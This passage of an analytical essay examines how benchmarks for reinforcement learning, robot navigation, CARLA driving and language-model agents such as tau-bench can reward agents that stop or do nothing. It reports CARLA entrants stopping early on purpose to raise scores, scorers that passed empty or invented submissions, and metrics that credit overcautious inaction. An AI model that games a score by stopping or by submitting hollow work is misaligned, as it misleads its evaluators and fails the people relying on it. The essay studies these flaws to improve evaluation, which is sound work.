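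In the maze, about 70% of episodes took the short route at the beginning of training and about 10% took the long one. The method learned to avoid the guard, and by about the fifteenth batch up to half of the episodes took the long route. None of them was ever among the worst 5%, so the method never learned from them. After about ten updates, the worst 5% in most batches consisted entirely of episodes with a return of −32. The final results, with those of an ordinary policy gradient and of the remedy that Greenberg and colleagues propose, were:

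| Training method | Mean return | CVaR (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR method | −32 | −32 |
| Greenberg and colleagues' method | 2 | −7 |

The standard method's agent never reached the target, but its CVaR was much better than the ordinary policy gradient's, which took the short route and sometimes met the guard. Someone who compared only these two agents on their worst episodes would choose the useless one. The maze has no null action, so this agent kept choosing directions to walk in. The problem isn't limited to policy gradients, since an agent that learned the whole distribution of returns and trained on its lower end also finished with −32 on both measures.

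The remedy has two parts. The first starts α at 1, so that the method learns from all episodes, and lowers it gradually to 0.05 over the first 80% of training. The second runs more episodes in which the guard is present and expensive, and corrects for this when computing the update. Neither part worked alone. With only the second, the agent still never learned from the long route, and with only the first, it learned the short route while α was high and stopped trying the long one before α was low enough to favour it. The combination works because it selects for difficult conditions instead of bad results, and a good policy can still do well in difficult conditions. The remedy requires control over the random events in training, which a simulator usually provides.

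In a driving test, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. The agent trained with the standard CVaR method stayed too far back. Because the reward penalised distance, its CVaR was even worse than that of the agent trained with the ordinary policy gradient. Greenberg and colleagues' method reduced the loss in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other two.

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, propose a solution that doesn't require control over random events. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α, so they optimise a weighted sum of CVaR and this average. The two terms are equal in principle, but training can estimate the second one step by step from every episode, including the successful ones. The quantile term can therefore still change the policy when the CVaR term gives a zero update.

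They tested this in a similar maze, with α at 0.1, 20 episodes per update and ten training runs for each method. The standard CVaR method failed because of its flat tail, while their method learned the safe route quickly and consistently. Return capping, an earlier alternative that lowers every return above a set value to that value, also achieved high returns but did not settle on the safe route in every run. In a pole-balancing task, the standard method slowly learned to avoid the risky area, so a CVaR objective doesn't always lead to inactivity. Luo and Delage haven't proved that their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, and they did not compare their method with Greenberg and colleagues' method, because that method needs control over the environment.

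They also left out some simulated walking robots that earlier work had used. In those tasks, policies could get high returns while wandering near the starting point, which made it hard to say what risk-averse behaviour would look like. A benchmark with tasks like these can fail to reveal an inactive agent even if the training method is perfect.

### Planners that find no safe path

An agent can also stop without having learned to. Many robots use a planner, a program that predicts how the surroundings will change and searches for a path that avoids collisions. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

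The simplest explanation is that a planner becomes less certain where people will be as it looks further ahead. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide. For every second the robot's planner looks ahead, its uncertainty about each person's position grows by half a metre to either side. Two seconds ahead, each person could be anywhere in a strip 2 metres wide. Together the strips fill the corridor, so a planner that rejects any path through them has no path left.

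Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that better predictions would not solve the problem. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone was going to walk, a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder would still block its way. In reality, people make room for each other and would often make room for the robot. A planner that predicts each person's path separately, as if the robot weren't there, leaves out the paths that would open up once the robot moved.

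Trautman's remedy is a model that predicts the movements of the robot and the people together. He tested several planners over 488 runs in a university dining hall during busy periods. The best version of his planner performed about as well as a human operator at densities close to 1 person per square metre. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Planners that are prone to freezing can therefore also endanger people. A planner that finds no good path may make the robot swerve instead of stopping, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

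A robot can become too cautious well before it freezes. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one experiment in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot didn't freeze until the density reached 0.55. Counting only complete stops would therefore miss much of the excessive caution.

Other remedies change the route or the planner's definition of a safe path. *Frozone* (2020) predicts which pedestrians could make the robot freeze and steers it around the area where it might freeze, but acknowledges that freezing is hard to avoid completely in dense crowds without human cooperation. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) compares three rules in a narrow corridor. A hard constraint forbids any predicted collision, a chance constraint allows a small probability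 of one, and a control barrier function limits how quickly the robot may approach a person.

| Pedestrians | Rule | Time to goal (s) | Closest distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Hard constraint | 16.8 | 0.73 |
| One | Barrier function | 6.8 | 0.89 |
| One | Chance constraint | 7.2 | 0.42 |
| Several | Hard constraint | 17.2 | 0.42 |
| Several | Barrier function | 6.0 | 0.28 |
| Several | Chance constraint | 16.4 | 0.18 |

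When the planner accounted for uncertainty in closed spaces, the hard constraint left it without a path or led to a collision. The paper concludes that both alternatives did better on time and closest distance, but the table fully supports this only for time. With one pedestrian, the barrier function was faster and kept a larger distance. With several pedestrians, both alternatives passed closer to people than the hard constraint did, so they may have gained some of their speed by being less safe.

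### Filters that block too much

A safety filter is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to a failure. If the filter is too strict, the agent may be unable to do its task, however well it has learned. Suppose a filter stops a robot from coming within 2 metres of any wall, and the only way to the goal is through a doorway 3 metres wide. The filter stops the robot every time it tries to go through. The robot's violation rate is zero, but no policy can reach the goal, so the agent never has a successful episode to learn from.

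*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter by two conditions. The filter must always output a safe action, and it must leave the proposed action unchanged if that action is already safe. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. Where stopping is always safe, a filter that stops the agent at every step meets the first condition but not the second.

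A perfect filter provably doesn't reduce the performance that training can eventually reach. An agent trained and deployed with the filter can do as well as the best policy that never fails. This doesn't guarantee that the policy is useful. If every route to the goal carries some risk of failure, however small, the best policy that never fails may be to stay put.

Oh and colleagues had to approximate the perfect filter. They trained a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium on two tasks, with five training runs each. One filter simulated what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then tried to reach a safe stop. It allowed no violations in either task, and final returns matched or exceeded those without a filter. The improvement was larger in the task where the car had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. A motionless car would receive little reward there, so this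 result is good evidence that a filter can prevent violations without causing inactivity. In the other task, the car drove to a goal among four pillars. That evidence is weaker because the car could often take the shortest path without meeting an obstacle.

Oh and colleagues also ran CPO without a filter. In the circle task, it earned almost no return within the budget of 150,000 steps, but with longer training its return rose to about that of ordinary training. Someone who tested it at the end of the budget could have mistaken an agent that was still learning for one that had settled on doing nothing.

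## Does a combined score of safety and progress solve the problem?

A violation rate doesn't measure progress, so one remedy is to combine the two in a single score. If the score is progress multiplied by a safety factor, an agent that never moves scores zero, however few rules it breaks. The public leaderboard for CARLA, an open-source simulator for testing self-driving software, uses a score of this kind. But until March 2025, competitors could raise their scores by driving for about a kilometre and then stopping on purpose.

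### CARLA's driving score

On the leaderboard, an agent drives along set routes through simulated towns. For each route, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* give the formula

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the agent drives. The infraction penalty starts at 1, and in version 2.0 each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. An agent that covers 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. A motionless agent scores 0 × 1 = 0.

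CARLA has two other rules against inactivity, but neither does much to discourage an early stop. The first penalizes driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. CARLA applies this penalty each time the agent completes a quarter of the route, so an agent that stops before completing the first quarter never receives it. The second rule ends the route if the agent takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. The agent then can't go any further, but it keeps the points it already has.

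### When stopping pays

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when an agent should stop. Suppose the agent commits infractions at a constant rate, so that every kilometre multiplies its penalty by the same factor I. After a fraction x of a route of L kilometres, its expected score is about

score = 100 × x × I^(xL)

Driving on raises x but lowers the penalty. At the best stopping point the derivative is zero:

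100 × I^(xL) × (1 + xL ln I) = 0

Only the bracket can be zero, so

x = −1 / (L ln I)

Since I is below 1, ln I is negative and x is positive. If x is above 1, the agent should finish the route.

For their own driving model, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 and used a route length L of 10.295 km. This gives x = 0.115 of the route, or about 1.2 km. By the formula, the model would score 4.2 if it stopped there and 0.02 if it drove to the end.

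The best stopping distance is xL = −1/ln I, which doesn't depend on the length of the route. An agent with I at 0.43 should stop after 1.2 km whether the route is 5 km long or 50. (Zimmerlin and colleagues also give the average length of these routes as 12.39 km. That would change the fraction to 0.096 but leave the distance the same.)

Much better drivers can also raise their scores by stopping early. On a 10.295 km route, stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907. An agent whose only infractions are collisions with vehicles reaches this threshold at about two collisions per route.

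The formula is approximate because it treats every route as average. Suppose an agent hits four pedestrians over two routes. If it hits two on each, both penalties are 0.25. If it hits all four on one route, the penalties are 1 and 0.06, which average 0.53. Real agents do better on some routes than others, so they tend to score higher than the formula predicts.

### Early stopping in practice

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested the idea on CARLA's 20 long validation routes. Their model, TransFuser++, had learned to drive by imitating a rule-based planner. In one version they set its target speed to zero after 1.5 km, a little beyond the calculated optimum, because I and L were only estimates. They also trained a model without any data from the town that contains the test routes. The results are averages over three evaluations:

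| Training data | Stops early? | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town left out | No | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town left out | Yes | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

With data from all towns, stopping early raised the score more than fivefold, although the model drove no better. Someone who saw only the last column would think the early-stopping version drove much better. The completion column shows what happened. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) uses completion and penalty alongside the driving score to tell a lack of progress from a high number of violations. Multiplying completion by penalty doesn't reproduce the score (68.53 × 0.04 is 2.7, not 0.96), because CARLA averages each measure over the routes separately.

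Other competitors did the same. *CarLLaVA* (2024), which describes another leaderboard entry, says that stopping early can maximise the driving score. Its agent stopped after driving a set distance, but only once the steering was nearly straight, to avoid stopping in an intersection where other vehicles could crash into it.

Zimmerlin and colleagues report that none of the good submissions completed more than 18.1% of the test routes, and infer that all of them stopped early in some form. Low completion alone doesn't prove this, since an agent can also get stuck or lose its way. But when the organisers announced version 2.1 of the CARLA leaderboard, they explained that participants had found they could score higher by ending the simulation partway through, because moving on risked more penalties than staying still. They called such strategies contrary to the spirit of the leaderboard.

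### Two new formulas

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the accumulated penalty with the penalty per kilometre:

normalised score = 100 × x × I

If the infraction rate is constant, I stays the same however far the agent drives, so the score rises in proportion to x. A motionless agent still scores 0. In the paper's tests, every penalty factor was also multiplied by 0.2 to keep the scores in a similar range to the old ones. The TransFuser++ model trained on all towns scored 4.94 under the new formula when it kept driving. When it stopped early, its average penalty per kilometre was 0.18, which at 11.47% completion gives a score of roughly 2, so the new formula reverses the ranking.

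*PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses the normalised score on the same routes. Its planner scored 28.6 with 90.6% completion, and the rule-based expert planner scored 61.55 with 92.35%. Completion was almost equal, so most of the gap must come from infractions.

A drawback is that a single infraction matters less on a longer route. With the original factor of 0.5, one pedestrian collision on a 1 km route lowers the score by 50 points. On a 10 km route, I is 0.5^(1/10), or 0.93, so the same collision lowers the score by 7 points.

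The organisers chose a different formula. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, in force since March 2025, the penalty is

infraction penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. The agent that covered 80% of its route, hit a vehicle and ran a red light now scores 80/(1 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 38.1.

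If an agent's coefficients add up at a constant rate of k per kilometre, its score after a fraction x of the route is

score = 100x / (1 + kLx)

and the derivative is

100 / (1 + kLx)²

This is always positive, so by this formula driving on always raises the score.

But it may not raise it by much. Suppose that an agent with I at 0.43 commits no infractions except collisions with vehicles. That works out at 1.65 collisions per kilometre, and k is 1.16. On a 10.295 km route, the two versions of the formula give:

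| Stops after | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 7.7 |

*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) describes version 2.1 as a strong incentive to complete the route. The incentive is weak for a driver this bad, because the second half of the route adds only about half a point. It is much stronger for a good driver, whose score rises almost in proportion to the distance driven.

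An agent that keeps track of its own infractions can still gain by stopping after a lucky start. Suppose it hits a vehicle every 2 km on average, at random, on a 10 km route. If it gets halfway without a collision, it can stop and keep 50 points. If it drives on, it will have another 2.5 collisions on average, and its expected score is about 44. It will get halfway without a collision on only 8% of routes, so stopping there adds about half a point to its overall average, far less than early stopping could add under version 2.0.

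CARLA recommends against comparing results from the two versions, but both formulas remain in use. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses the new one, while *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) still multiplies the old factors. A reader therefore has to check which formula produced a published driving score.

### When the agent sees the hazard coming

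The argument that driving on always pays assumes a constant infraction rate. In reality, an agent may recognise a situation that it handles badly. Suppose it has driven half of a route without an infraction and predicts that it will hit a pedestrian if it continues. If it stops, it scores 50. If it continues, hits the pedestrian and drives the rest of the route perfectly, it scores 100/(1 + 1), which is also 50. (CARLA publishes the coefficients, but this example and the percentages below are calculations from them, not CARLA's own figures.)

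The same calculation gives a break-even point for every infraction. Beyond it, an agent with a clean record scores more by stopping than by committing the infraction and finishing the route:

| Predicted infraction | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 50% | 50% |
| Hitting a vehicle | 60% | 59% |
| Hitting a static object | 65% | 63% |
| Running a red light | 70% | 71% |
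| Running a stop sign | 80% | 80% |

For a single predicted infraction, the new formula hardly changes the incentive to stop. It differs from the old one mainly for agents that commit many infractions.

If the agent can't get past without hitting someone, we want it to stop wherever it is on the route. But the score favours stopping only in the second half. At 40% of the way, stopping earns 40 points and running the pedestrian over earns 50. Any score that multiplies or adds safety and progress sets an exchange rate between them, and here hitting one pedestrian counts the same as leaving half the route unfinished.

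Under version 2.1, the amount of progress needed to offset a collision also depends on the agent's earlier violations. The first pedestrian collision halves the score. An agent that has already hit nine pedestrians has a penalty multiplier of 1/10, and hitting a tenth pedestrian lowers it to 1/11, which cuts the score by only 9%. Under version 2.0, every pedestrian collision halves the remaining score.

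The exchange rate can affect rankings too. On Longest6 v2, a set of long CARLA routes, *PlanT 2.0* lists three planners:

| Planner | Driving score | Route completion | Pedestrian collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 74.7 | 98.8% | 0.03 |
| Rule-based expert | 73 | 100% | 0.00 |
| CaRL | 64 | 82% | 0.01 |

The planner with the highest score also hit pedestrians most often. Its score was only slightly higher than the expert's, and the difference could be partly chance. Someone who cared mainly about pedestrians would choose the expert, which also completed every route.

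An agent can sometimes wait for a hazard to disappear. In some CARLA scenarios, other road users can block the agent indefinitely, so CARLA clears the way after four minutes and adds a penalty coefficient of 0.4. An agent that waits and then finishes without another infraction scores 71, compared with 59 if it hits a vehicle instead. *PlanT 2.0* points out that a car could also avoid further collisions after a crash by waiting until the other vehicles disappear. However, this might end the route early, because CARLA ends a route after three minutes without any action.

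### Ratios of success and harm

Other researchers divide instead of multiplying. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained robots with two policies. One pursues the task, and the other takes over when a learned estimate of the risk gets too high and steers the robot back to safety. To compare this method with earlier ones, they used the ratio

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

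with both counts running from the start of training. The added 1s prevent division by zero. They also give a motionless agent a ratio of exactly 1, which places it above any agent with more violations than successes.

The following table gives three measures for the agents from the room example: this ratio, its inverse without the added 1s, and the share of clean successes, which are episodes where the agent reaches the goal without a violation. The last agent crosses the room three times without a hit and then never moves again.

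| Agent | Success ratio | Hits per goal | Clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motionless | 1 | undefined | 0% |
| Careful | 18.2 | 0.044 | 90% |
| Reckless | 2.3 | 0.43 | 70% |
| Three crossings, then stops | 4 | 0 | 3% |

The agent that stops after three crossings beats the reckless one on both ratios and has the best possible number of hits per goal. It needn't be more skilled, because the reckless agent has a 34% chance of starting with three clean crossings and could then stop. Neither ratio changes during the 97 episodes in which the agent does nothing.

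Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise their ratio, which could have favoured settings that produced a few early successes and then little activity. Their separate counts of successes and violations are evidence against this. In a task where the robot had to lift one block without toppling the others, the better version of their method had both the most successes and the fewest violations. The earlier methods often completed about as many tasks as the new one but committed many more violations. Readers can rule out inactivity from the two counts, but not from the ratio alone.

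The ratio is also unstable for very safe agents. After 50 successes and no violations, it is 51, and a single violation cuts it to 25.5.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) measured harm per unit of progress in 25 text adventure games. They marked actions that harm others in the games' source code and graded them from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. An agent's immorality is the sum of these grades over an episode, and its relative immorality is that sum divided by the percentage of the game's remaining points that it earned. They introduced the ratio because an agent that gets further in a game may have to do more harm.

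| Agent | Immorality | Completion | Relative immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CMPS | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| CMPS with oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

CALM uses a language model to propose actions and a learned policy to choose among them. CMPS adds a second language model that predicts which actions are immoral, and makes the agent very unlikely to choose those actions. The oracle version uses the games' own labels instead of predictions.

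A ranking by immorality alone puts the human expert last and the random agent ahead of CALM. Dividing immorality by completion corrects both placements. It also puts the oracle agent ahead of the human expert, although the agent earned only 3.5% of the points and the human finished every game. Their ratios aren't really comparable, because the agent never reached most of the situations the human had to deal with.

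If the score divides harm by progress, a motionless agent that does no harm gets 0/0, which is undefined. Agents that make almost no progress get erratic scores. When Hendrycks and colleagues started the random agent 60% of the way through the games, its immorality was 1.72, the lowest across its five starting points. But its relative immorality was 11.66, the highest, because its completion was only 0.15%. They left some ratios blank for another agent because its completion was negative.

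Stopping early improves this ratio as well. CALM and CMPS earned most of their points early in each episode, while their immorality grew at an almost constant rate. The last few points therefore came with the most harm per point, and an agent that stopped before earning them would look more moral.

### Counting only clean successes

Clean success gives no credit for partial progress, so it needs no exchange rate between safety and progress. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses it as the success rate on 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 metres long with one traffic scenario. An episode counts as a success only if the car reaches its destination in time and without an infraction. A car that never moves or always stops before the destination therefore scores 0%.

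Jia and colleagues also report the driving score, but they criticise it for encouraging overly cautious driving and for varying too much on long routes. In their example, an agent completes 90% of a route three times, running zero, one and two red lights, and scores 90, 63 and 44.1. Short routes reduce this variation. They also remove the incentive to stop early that Zimmerlin and colleagues found, because on a 150-metre route an agent would need about 13 vehicle collisions per kilometre before stopping early raised its score. However, an agent that sees a hazard ahead can still earn driving-score points by stopping, and only the success rate gives no credit for this.

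Driving score and success rate can rank agents differently. In Jia and colleagues' results, a driving model called VAD had a driving score of 39.42 and a success rate of 10%, while TCP-traj scored 36.78 with a success rate of 26.82%. VAD completed far fewer routes cleanly, so its higher score came from partial credit. AD-MLP is an extreme case. It predicts a car's path from the car's past movement and has no view of the road, and Zimmerlin and colleagues list it with a driving score of 18.05 and a success rate of zero.

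Clean success treats every failure alike, which is its main weakness. Standing still, running a stop sign and hitting a pedestrian all count as 0, so an agent that has committed one infraction isn't penalized for any more. In the room, the reckless agent scores 70% and the motionless one 0%, which is the wrong order if the obstacle is a person. Clean success therefore needs to be reported with a severity-weighted count of violations. It is also uninformative on long routes, where even a fairly good driver may commit at least one infraction every time.

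### Requiring a minimum of progress

An evaluator can also count the safety score only if the agent makes a minimum amount of progress. nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of human drivers, compares the planner's progress with that of the human in the recording and gives the planner zero for the scenario if it falls too far short. Comparing with a human avoids penalising a planner for waiting at a red light where the human also waited.

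A motionless agent fails the gate in any scenario where the human moved, but an agent can pass the gate and then stop. If version 2.0 of CARLA's score had a gate at 20% of the route (an invented threshold), the agent with I at 0.43 would fail if it stopped at 11.5%, but it could stop at 20% and score 3.5, compared with 0.02 for the full route. Raising the gate to 90% would move the best stopping point to 90%. A high gate requires an agent to drive most of the route, but it also fails an agent that stops for a good reason, such as a blocked road.

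The gate works best if the evaluator ranks the passing agents by violations alone. If the minimum is 80 goals, only the careful agent in the room qualifies, but if it is 3, the agent that stops after three crossings wins.

### Plotting return against cost

Plotting return against cost, which Safety Gym measures separately, avoids the need to set an exchange rate between them. Each agent is a point on the plot, and a motionless agent is at the origin if nothing runs into it. The reader still has to decide how much return is enough.

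The plot is useful for comparing a safety method with an agent that acts only some of the time. If an agent sets off in a fraction f of its episodes and otherwise stays put, its average return and cost are both f times what they would be if it always set off. Varying f from 0 to 1 therefore gives every point on the straight line between the origin and the agent that always sets off. A safety method is worth having only if its cost is below this line at the same return.

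In the Safety Gym experiments, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 24% of PPO's return and 24.5% of its cost rate. Running PPO in about a quarter of the episodes and leaving the robot idle in the rest would give nearly the same averages, so they alone don't show that PPO-Lagrangian did better than this mix. They also don't show that the trained robots behaved that way, and the comparison is rough because the cost rate, unlike the return, covers the whole of training. CMPS clearly did better than mixing CALM with inactivity, since it kept 99% of CALM's completion with 61% of its immorality.

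Hendrycks and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They calculated what each agent's immorality and completion would have been if they had stopped it after different numbers of actions, and plotted the results as a curve. Because early progress in these games does the least harm, stopping CALM partway through an episode gives a better trade-off than running it in only some episodes. CMPS still did less harm than CALM with early stopping at every number of actions they tried.

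## Can a do-nothing agent pass tests of language-model agents?

Most tests of language-model agents measure whether the agent completes a task, so an agent that does nothing should score close to zero. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the same tasks.

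### How tau-bench grades an agent

In each episode, a language model works as a customer-service agent for an airline or an online shop. It has tools that read or change a database of customers and orders, and a written policy with rules such as who can get a refund. A second language model plays the customer.

When the episode ends, the grader resets the data, carries out a reference solution and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left behind. It does this by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the database contents, so a single wrong entry makes the agent fail. Some tasks also have required outputs, which are pieces of text that must appear in the agent's messages. The rule is

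reward = 1 if the databases match and every required output appears, otherwise 0

Grading the final state prevents an agent from passing by merely claiming to have changed a booking. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) lists several other benchmarks that grade this way, including WebArena and OSWorld.

A do-nothing agent can pass tasks where the correct outcome is no change. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund on a non-refundable ticket.

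1. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse. The reference solution therefore changes nothing, and the reference database is the same as the starting one.
2. The do-nothing agent returns at once, so its database is also the same as the starting one.
3. The two databases match. The task has no required outputs, so there is nothing else to check, and the agent gets a reward of 1.

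*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes success in tau-bench as modifying the database to match the expected outcome. That description fits a task like rebooking a flight. In the refund task, however, the agent should leave the database unchanged, so the grader can't distinguish a well-reasoned refusal from no response.

### What trivial agents score

Zhu and colleagues ran two trivial agents. One did nothing and the other output all the data without changing any of it:

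| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

The second agent scores slightly higher because a few tasks require text that its output is certain to include, such as the number "4". The grader only checks that the text appears somewhere in the output and doesn't penalise the agent for including anything else.

Repeating the test can make the do-nothing agent look more reliable than an agent that usually succeeds. Tau-bench also uses a measure called pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of k attempts. An agent that passes every task with a probability of 0.8 has a pass^1 of 80%, but its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The do-nothing agent does the same thing every time, so it gets 38% for any k.

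Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, later found a lower figure for retail. They ran tau-bench's own grading code without any language model and found that an empty trajectory satisfies 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The earlier figure of 6.0% would be about 7 tasks. Both papers describe the affected tasks as those that need no database change and no output, so a difference in definition probably doesn't explain the gap. Neither paper explains it, but the two teams may have used different versions of the tasks. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found two copies of tau-bench whose reference solutions differ on 3 of the 50 airline tasks.

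WebArena, where agents operate copies of real websites, has the same problem as tau-bench. A do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of its tasks. Some of its questions have "N/A" as the correct answer, and the language model that judges the replies accepts an empty one.

Zhang and colleagues found a much higher score in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. Its agents download trade records from an unreliable mock service, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned data with a short description and a log. The original scorer never compared the data with the correct records. It checked, for example, whether the file had as many rows as the agent declared, so an empty file declared to have zero rows passed. An empty file with a well-formed description and a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file.

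Real models benefited from this too. In one set of five episodes, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.523 with the original scorer but zero against the correct records, so the original scorer gave about half marks for filling in the forms. It gave no marks for complete inactivity, however, as GPT-4o-mini never submitted anything and scored zero on both measures.

Zhu and colleagues used cases like these to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is organised around two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a passing grade indicates success. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. One item on the checklist requires developers to publish the score of a trivial agent. Only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met it,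 because its paper includes results for a plain search engine.

### Why acting can score worse than not acting

Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 (38%) reward an agent for leaving the database alone. The do-nothing agent passes all of these and fails the other 31. An agent that acts loses a point for each of the 19 tasks where it makes a change, and gains a point for each of the 31 that it solves:

tasks passed = 19 − tasks spoiled + tasks solved

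The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 tasks. Another agent beats it only by solving more of the other 31 than it spoils of those 19. If customers talk the agent into improper changes in 9 of the 19, it has to solve at least 10 of the 31. The GPT-4o agent's 35% corresponds to 17.5 tasks per run, so on average it spoiled 1.5 more of the 19 than it solved of the 31.

Solving the other 31 is hard because there is no partial credit. An agent that books the right flight but charges the wrong credit card scores the same as one that books nothing. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reviewed the logs of agents on this benchmark and found that some had used the wrong card to book flights.

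Some of the failures come from errors in the benchmark. According to the *Benchmark* page on the leaderboard's website, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys or contradictions in the policy. An agent that acts correctly can fail such a task. The do-nothing agent passes if the incorrect answer is "no change".

An agent can also deserve a score below 38%. An airline might well prefer an agent that answers nobody to one that regularly refunds non-refundable tickets. But the score, like CARLA's driving score, fixes how much violations count against completed work. Here one improper refund cancels out one correctly handled request, and the airline may weigh them differently.

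HAL, a leaderboard by Kapoor and colleagues, includes real models that did worse than a do-nothing agent. HAL runs each model inside one or more agent designs, the software that gives the model instructions and carries out its actions. One design, Tool-Calling, was written for tau-bench, and another, the Generalist, is meant for many kinds of tasks.

Liu analysed the 41 airline tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Six of the ten models run in the Generalist passed only 10% to 20% of them. Even if they had passed all nine other tasks, none of the six would have scored above about 35% overall. In Tool-Calling, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 22% of the 41 tasks, so it can't have passed more than 18 of the 50. That is only one fewer than the do-nothing agent passed, and the difference could easily be chance. The Generalist's low scores had another cause. All these models date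 from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

### Episodes that were never graded

Tau-bench calculates a reward only when an episode formally ends. This happens when the agent uses a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human employee, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often finished its work, sent the customer a closing message and exited without using such a tool. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded a failure.

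Liu found that the grader had run in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's. To grade the rest, Liu took the actions that the agent had actually performed, replayed them in a fresh copy of the environment and applied tau-bench's own rule. No model had to run again. The Generalist's pooled accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed a 13-point gap with Tool-Calling. For the six models with the lowest published scores, the results were:

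| Model | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded | Tool-Calling, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| o3 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

A do-nothing agent would pass at least 10 of these 41 tasks (24%), because it passes 19 of the full 50 and at most 9 of those are outside the 41. In the published results, all six models scored below that level. After regrading, DeepSeek R1 matched it and the other five exceeded it. The fault had made active agents look less useful than an inactive one, even though the ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions.

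But the correction also gives the Generalist credit that a do-nothing agent would get. By Liu's per-model figures, regrading turned about 77 failures into passes. Only 23 of these were on tasks that require a change to the database, and in each the agent had made that change. Accuracy on tasks of this kind rose from 0.28 to 0.33, which is solid evidence that HAL had failed to count some completed work. The other 54 or so were on tasks that only read the database, where tau-bench passes any episode that leaves the data unchanged, even if the agent gave the customer wrong information. The comparison with Tool-Calling is still fair, because the same rule applies to both designs, but the rise to 0.43 overstates how much useful work the regrading uncovered.

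The same fault can hide the original flaw. A do-nothing agent that exits without a formal ending would never reach the grader, so HAL would record 0% instead of 38%. Someone using such an agent to check the benchmark would wrongly conclude that it was sound.

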